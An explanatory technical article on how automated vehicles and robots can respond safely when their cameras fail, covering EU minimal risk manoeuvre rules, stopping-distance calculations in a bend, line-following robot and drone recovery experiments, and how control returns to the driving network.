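Some camera failures leave too little information to drive on, however well trained the controller is. The car then needs a fallback, a response that replaces normal driving. Separate software has to provide it, because a network such as DAVE-2 keeps producing steering commands even when the camera image is black.

### The minimal risk condition

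Rules for automated vehicles generally treat stopping as the goal. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". A minimal risk manoeuvre brings the vehicle to that state. The regulation applies to certain driverless vehicles, such as shuttles on fixed routes and cars that park themselves, but not to driver-assistance systems. The Commission has since amended it, but the requirements below come from the 2022 text.

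If a fault hardly affects the driving, the system only has to respond safely, so a dirty rear camera might not require a stop. If a failure prevents the system from driving, it must bring the car to a stop. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², although it may brake harder after a severe failure. It should also aim to stop in the safest possible place and warn passengers and other traffic.

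The safest place to stop depends on the road and the fault. In two examples from Connected Automated Driving's glossary entry *Minimal risk condition*, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward LiDAR might halt at once.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists stopping in the lane as an acceptable outcome, along with stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway or driving to a parking spot. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an engineering association's proposal from two months before the vote, points out that the text required manufacturers to report a failure to reach the stopped condition,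 but not a stop in an unsafe place, which it did not define. If a car lost sight of the road and stopped just past a bend, where approaching drivers could not see it, that might therefore not have counted as a failure.

### Eight possible responses

| Response | What it needs | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last steering command | A good last command | The road's curvature changes, or the command included a correction |
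| Follow the last planned path by dead reckoning | A planned path, the car's speed and its turning rate | Someone moves into the path, or the car had misjudged its heading |
| Slow down | Some remaining view, or a fault that will soon pass | The car is completely blind, or fast traffic is close behind |
| Stop in the lane | Enough steering information to stay in the lane while braking | On a motorway, in a tunnel or just past a blind bend |
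| Pull over using other sensors | A clear view to the side and rear, and a known place to stop | The remaining sensors miss a cyclist or a vehicle alongside |
| Clean the lens | Evidence that dirt is the cause, and a washer, wiper or heater | The car is moving and water briefly hides what was still visible |
| Hand over to a person | An attentive driver and enough time | The driver is looking away, or the car is in a bend |
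| Move back to where vision worked | A record of the path, free space behind and a fault tied to the place | Traffic is following, or the fault moves with the car |

A car can combine several of these responses. It might follow its last planned path while braking, stop in the lane, and then clean the lens. How much it can do before leaving the lane depends mostly on its speed.

### Stopping blind in a 50-metre bend

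Suppose a car is in the middle of its lane, with 0.75 metres to spare on each side, when it reaches a bend with a radius of 50 metres. The camera fails and the wheels stay straight. By the lane-departure formula, the car crosses the edge of its lane after 8.7 metres. If its software takes a time t to detect the fault and then brakes with deceleration a, the car stops after

d = vt + v² / 2a.

The table uses a = 3 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

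| Speed | Detection delay | Distance to stop | Sideways error with straight wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | None | 5.1 m | 0.26 m |
| 20 km/h | 0.5 s | 7.9 m | 0.62 m |
| 50 km/h | None | 32 m | 9.4 m |
| 50 km/h | 0.5 s | 39 m | 13.5 m |

At 20 km/h, the car barely stops inside its lane with the half-second delay. The highest speed from which it can stop in time is 21 km/h with the delay and 26 km/h with instant detection. If the car already points one degree towards the outside of the bend, it can travel only 7.8 metres before crossing the line, which is too short a distance to stop from 20 km/h with the delay.

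At 50 km/h, the car can't stop within 8.7 metres even by braking harder. It would have to decelerate at about 11 m/s² from the moment of the fault, which is more than ordinary tyres can manage on dry asphalt. If it hasn't braked after half a second, it has already travelled 6.9 of the 8.7 metres.

Steering makes a much larger difference. Suppose the fault happens halfway round a right-angled bend, with 39.3 metres of the bend left, and the car holds the bend's curvature while it brakes. It needs 39.1 metres to stop, so it comes to rest in its lane just before the road straightens. If it braked without steering, it would end up more than 13 metres outside the bend.

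An error of 5 per cent in the held curvature uses up the whole margin, as it did with a frozen image, and an initial heading error of one degree uses up 0.68 metres of it. Holding the steering wheel still may not be accurate enough, because many cars then turn more tightly as they slow down. The software can do better by calculating the actual curvature, which is the turning rate measured by the gyroscope divided by the car's speed, and steering to keep it constant.

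The tyres also have to brake and turn at once. At 50 km/h the bend alone requires 3.9 m/s² of lateral acceleration, and braking at 3 m/s² raises the total to √(3.9² + 3²), or 4.9 m/s². On a slippery road with a friction coefficient of 0.45, the tyres could hold the bend but not brake that hard at the same time.

The title of ISO's draft international standard *Intelligent transport systems* (2023) lists "straight-stop" and "in-lane stop" as separate manoeuvres. At 50 km/h in this bend, the choice of manoeuvre determines whether the car stays in its lane.

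### Planned paths, washers and drivers

A planner that outputs waypoints has an advantage over DAVE-2 here, because its last good plan covers the road ahead and not just the current steering. At 50 km/h, a four-second plan reaches about 56 metres ahead, and the car needs only 39 metres to stop. The fallback can brake along that path, ignoring the plan's timing. If a bend ends before the car stops, the planned path straightens too, whereas holding the last curvature would steer the car out of its lane.

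Dead reckoning is accurate enough for such a short distance. If the gyroscope's reading is off by 0.1 degrees a second (an assumed figure), the car ends up about 12 centimetres to one side by the time it stops. The one-degree heading error at the start moves it nearly six times as far sideways. However, a plan made from the last good image can't account for a pedestrian who stepped into the road afterwards.

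Slowing down without stopping makes sense when the car can still see something. On the nuScenes car, losing the front camera leaves the lane edges visible up to about 4.5 metres ahead. The car could stop within that distance from 14 km/h, assuming half a second to react and braking at 3 m/s². It would still need another sensor to detect obstacles straight ahead. If the car is completely blind, slowing down gives a short fault more time to clear, but the car still leaves its lane after the same distance.

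Gentle braking reduces the gap that the driver behind needs to avoid a collision. Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, and the driver behind reacts after 1.8 seconds, the average that Rubaiyat's group used, and then brakes at 7 m/s². That driver needs a gap of about 8.5 metres if the blind car brakes at 3 m/s², but 25 metres if it brakes at 7 m/s². Stopping quickly is safer for the blind car itself, so its best braking rate depends partly on whether anything is close behind.

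Pulling over takes longer than stopping in its lane and requires more information. The car has to find the shoulder, check that nobody is alongside and keep steering accurately without the failed camera. A car with a good LiDAR and a map may manage this after losing one camera, but pulling over is a poor plan when lorry spray has blocked both the camera and the LiDAR.

Cleaning the lens removes mud but does not fix a frozen image. The European Commission requires the system to switch on equipment such as wipers and heating when necessary. If a washer takes one second, a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time, possibly with a worse view than before. Unless another camera covers the same view, it is safer to stop before washing.

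Handing over to a person is often too slow. The average driver takes 1.8 seconds to react, during which the car covers 25 metres. The car therefore has to keep steering until the driver takes over, unlike the old version of openpilot that stopped controlling the car when its camera data disappeared. Under the automated lane keeping rules from UNECE, the UN body responsible for vehicle standards, the car must also suspend films and other distractions on its own screens as soon as it asks the driver to take over. The driver may still not respond, so the car must be able to stop automatically. *Classification of Minimal Risk Maneuver for Automated Driving* (Yoshino, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2022) includes an unanswered request among the triggers for a minimal risk manoeuvre.

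A remote operator may not be able to see the road either, since the pictures usually come from the car's own cameras. The EU regulation does not allow the operator to drive the car, but once it has stopped, the operator can request that it move to a better spot nearby at up to 6 km/h, using whatever systems still work.

### A robot that searches for its line

Two recent experiments tested responses that go beyond stopping. *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (Berntzen, Fatima and Moonen, 2026) tested a small simulated robot that follows a painted line indoors. The robot has two driven wheels and one forward-facing camera, which also measures depth.

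The steering is not learned. Twenty times a second, the program finds the line by its colour and calculates e, the distance from the line's centre to the middle of the image, as a fraction of half the image width. The steering command is then

u = 0.9e + 0.1 × (change in e per second).

The robot's only neural network detects obstacles, so the experiment does not test how an end-to-end controller would behave with this recovery method. It tests only the method itself, which could be connected to such a controller.

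While the robot drives, it estimates its own movement by visual odometry, which means tracking small visible features from one image to the next. Each time it has moved more than 10 centimetres with the line in view, it stores its position as a "breadcrumb". If the line then disappears for 0.6 seconds and no obstacle is in the way, recovery begins:

1. The robot spins on the spot for up to two seconds, with looser colour checks than usual. It accepts the line only after five good images in a row, which keeps it from following a stray reflection.
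2. If spinning fails, it drives to the nearest breadcrumb more than 10 centimetres away, for at most eight seconds, and spins again. It gives up after three such cycles.

Berntzen and colleagues made the line disappear 119 times on three courses.

| Course | Line losses | Recovered | By spinning alone | After driving to a breadcrumb | Median recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oval | 26 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 3.48 s |
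| Narrow turns | 49 | 45 | 24 | 21 | 0.85 s |
| Triangle | 44 | 38 | 8 | 30 | 4.27 s |
| All | 119 | 103 (86.6%) | 34 | 69 | 3.26 s |

Spinning worked best on the narrow turns, where part of the line was often still close to the robot's view. On the oval, the line usually left the view completely, so the robot had to drive back.

The robot failed 16 times: six on the oval, six on the triangle and four on the narrow turns. In some failures, it had swerved around an obstacle and ended up too far from any breadcrumb. In others, an obstacle covered the line throughout the search, or drift in the visual odometry sent the robot to the wrong place. Several failures combined these problems, and the group did not assign each one a single cause. The first stage can make the second harder, because visual odometry with a single camera works badly while the robot spins on the spot.

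The recovery times are slightly optimistic because they cover only successes, and a failed search could last more than 20 seconds. A tenth of the successes took 0.41 seconds or less, which is shorter than the 0.6 seconds the robot waits before it starts searching. The published algorithm starts timing after that wait, which would explain the short times. If the recovery times were measured this way, the median from loss to recovery is closer to 3.9 seconds.

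A more serious problem is that the line disappeared only temporarily, so some of the 103 recoveries may have happened because it came back. The study had no comparison robot that stopped and waited. The camera also worked throughout, since the software removed only the line from its view. In a real blackout, the robot would lose its visual odometry along with the line and could not find its way back to a breadcrumb.

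### A drone that does not know why it is blind

Zhang and Jiao (2026), in *Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages*, compared waiting with moving when a drone's camera stopped delivering images. They simulated a small quadrotor flying around a circle with a radius of one metre at 0.19 metres a second. It had a stereo camera and inertial sensors, but no satellite positioning.

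Each flight had one of two kinds of outage. In a timed outage, the images stopped for eight seconds and then returned, wherever the drone was. In a place-bound outage, they stopped when the drone entered a 1.35-metre stretch of the route and returned only when it left. The drone has no way to distinguish the two when the images stop, but waiting restores the images only in a timed outage.

Zhang and Jiao's recovery software brakes the drone and backs it up about half a metre along its recorded path. If the images return, the outage either depends on location or ended by chance, so the drone settles, rejoins its route and flies without stopping through the stretch where the images cut out. If the images don't return, it waits up to six seconds before continuing without them. The table gives the number of flights completed out of 96 (48 simulated scenes, each flown twice). MPPI is a flight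 controller that samples thousands of possible movements and combines the best ones, and SimpleFlight is a learned controller.

| Response | Timed outage | Place-bound outage |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait (MPPI) | 93 | 0 |
| Continue (MPPI) | 70 | 69 |
| Continue (SimpleFlight) | 66 | 78 |
| Back up, then continue (MPPI) | 92 | 70 |
| Back up, then continue (MPPI with stored map) | 93 | 85 |
| Back up, then continue (SimpleFlight) | 94 | 83 |

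Stopping was clearly the right choice in timed outages but failed in place-bound ones, where 13 of the 96 waiting drones also drifted or tilted so badly that a safety check ended the flight. The combined strategy did well in both.

The place-bound results are weaker evidence for backing up than they seem. With MPPI and no map, the drones that backed up completed 70 flights, and those that continued completed 69. With SimpleFlight, the drones that backed up completed five more flights, which could be chance. Backing up mainly let the drone tell the two kinds of outage apart, so that one strategy could handle both. A drone that waited eight seconds and then continued might have done nearly as well, although it would have been blind for longer at a stretch. Zhang and Jiao did not test that and list it as future work.

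They also looked at why stopping and backing up worked. In the recorded flights, the position estimate drifted by about 8 centimetres in four seconds and 25 to 30 centimetres in seven, and the drift grew at a similar rate whatever the drone did. The flights therefore did not support the obvious explanation that a stationary drone accumulates less error while it is blind.

The difference arose when the images came back, and seeing familiar surfaces again mattered more than limiting the drift. If the drone was looking at surfaces it had seen before the outage, its tracking software matched them to the earlier images and removed all but 2 to 8 per cent of the accumulated error. Drones that came out on the far side of the dark stretch saw new surfaces and had nothing to match, and only some of them regained a good position estimate. Of 20 MPPI flights that regained a bad estimate, 18 finished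 with the stored map, whereas 4 would have finished with visual tracking alone.

In cars, this finding applies to systems that track their position over time or follow a stored map. DAVE-2 has no position estimate to correct, so it can steer as soon as the road is visible again, even on an unfamiliar road.

### Why a car can't simply back up or spin

Backing up is harder for a car than for the drone, which had to reverse only half a metre through empty air. A car at 50 km/h that takes half a second to detect a fault and then brakes at 3 m/s² stops 39 metres past the point where it last had a view of the road. Reversing over that distance at 5 km/h takes 28 seconds, during which the car moves towards drivers who expect it to go forwards. The car also needs a working rear camera and must steer accurately in reverse.

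An ordinary car can't spin on the spot. To face another direction, it has to drive in an arc much wider than a lane or move back and forth across the road. That may be acceptable in the line-following robot's warehouse aisle, but not on a street with oncoming traffic.

Often neither movement would help, because mud on the lens or a broken camera travels with the car, and waiting, reversing or turning doesn't change the view. A fog bank or low sun in a bend is more like the drone's place-bound outage, and a burst of lorry spray is more like the timed one. The drone study leaves out faults that stay with the vehicle, which are probably the most important ones for a covered lens. Dealing with them requires cleaning, a second sensor or a repair.

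Neither experiment tests a network that steers from camera images, since the drone's learned controllers receive position estimates. The camera-fault tests on end-to-end networks, in CARLA and on the Volkswagen, recorded whether the car failed or arrived, but did not include a program to stop the blinded car and later return control to the network. The nearest equivalent is the drone mentioned earlier that recovered in flight after losing a depth camera.

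Standard driving benchmarks are poorly suited to testing whether a car stops once it cannot see the road. Bench2Drive gives almost no credit for staying still, and NAVSIM's four-second plans are too short to cover a stop from 50 km/h, which takes 5.1 seconds including the detection delay.

### Returning control to the network

When the images come back, the fallback controller should stay in control beyond the first good one. A loose connector can restore the picture for a moment and lose it again, and the car would then switch back and forth between two controllers that may steer differently. The usual solution is to make the car slower to leave the fallback than to enter it.

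The bursty image stream described earlier, which loses 20 per cent of its frames in bursts averaging ten, shows how long the wait has to be. If a stopped car requires one second of unbroken good images, this stream will meet the requirement about every 3.5 seconds. Requiring five seconds raises the interval to about 72 seconds, and requiring ten raises it to nearly an hour. A timer therefore filters out rapid flickering, but it cannot confirm that the connector has been fixed.

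The European Commission has a stricter rule, which lets the vehicle leave the minimal risk condition only after self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. If mud caused the stop, the car could wash the lens and check that the fixed patch has disappeared from its images. If the camera froze, the car could restart it and check that the image counter advances.

Both experiments used delays during recovery. Berntzen and colleagues had the robot pause for 0.6 seconds after it found the line, then kept the looser colour checks for another 0.8 seconds. They report that it went straight back into recovery only a few times, all on the triangle, where it often regained the line next to a sharp corner. They did not test the robot without the delays, so it is unclear how many repeats the delays prevented.

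Zhang and Jiao's software had stricter requirements and waited for three further visual updates after the images returned. A drone that had stopped then had to stay nearly still for half a second, within a metre of its route, before gradually returning to normal flight over at least three seconds. If it could not settle within three seconds, it stayed where it was. A drone that was already moving braked and settled first if its position estimate had jumped by more than 30 centimetres. These precautions made the drones finish 9 to 14 seconds behind schedule.

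A car could use a similar blend,

u = (1 − β) · u_fallback + β · u_network,

where u is the steering and β rises smoothly from 0 to 1. This avoids a sudden jerk, but it is only safe if the two commands roughly agree. If the fallback steers left around an obstacle and the network steers right, the average goes straight into it. A car that has already stopped can avoid the problem by giving the network full control before it moves off.

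Faulty images can still affect a network with memory after the camera recovers. A controller that uses the last 16 images, taken at 30 a second, needs about half a second of good images to replace the faulty ones. A recurrent state may hold traces of the fault for longer, so engineers could reset it and let the network run on good images before its commands reach the wheels.

Even after the camera view returns, the car may be in a situation that the network's training never covered, such as standing still at an angle in the middle of a bend. Some agents in CARLA braked for another vehicle and never set off again, and the car could also stay stopped.
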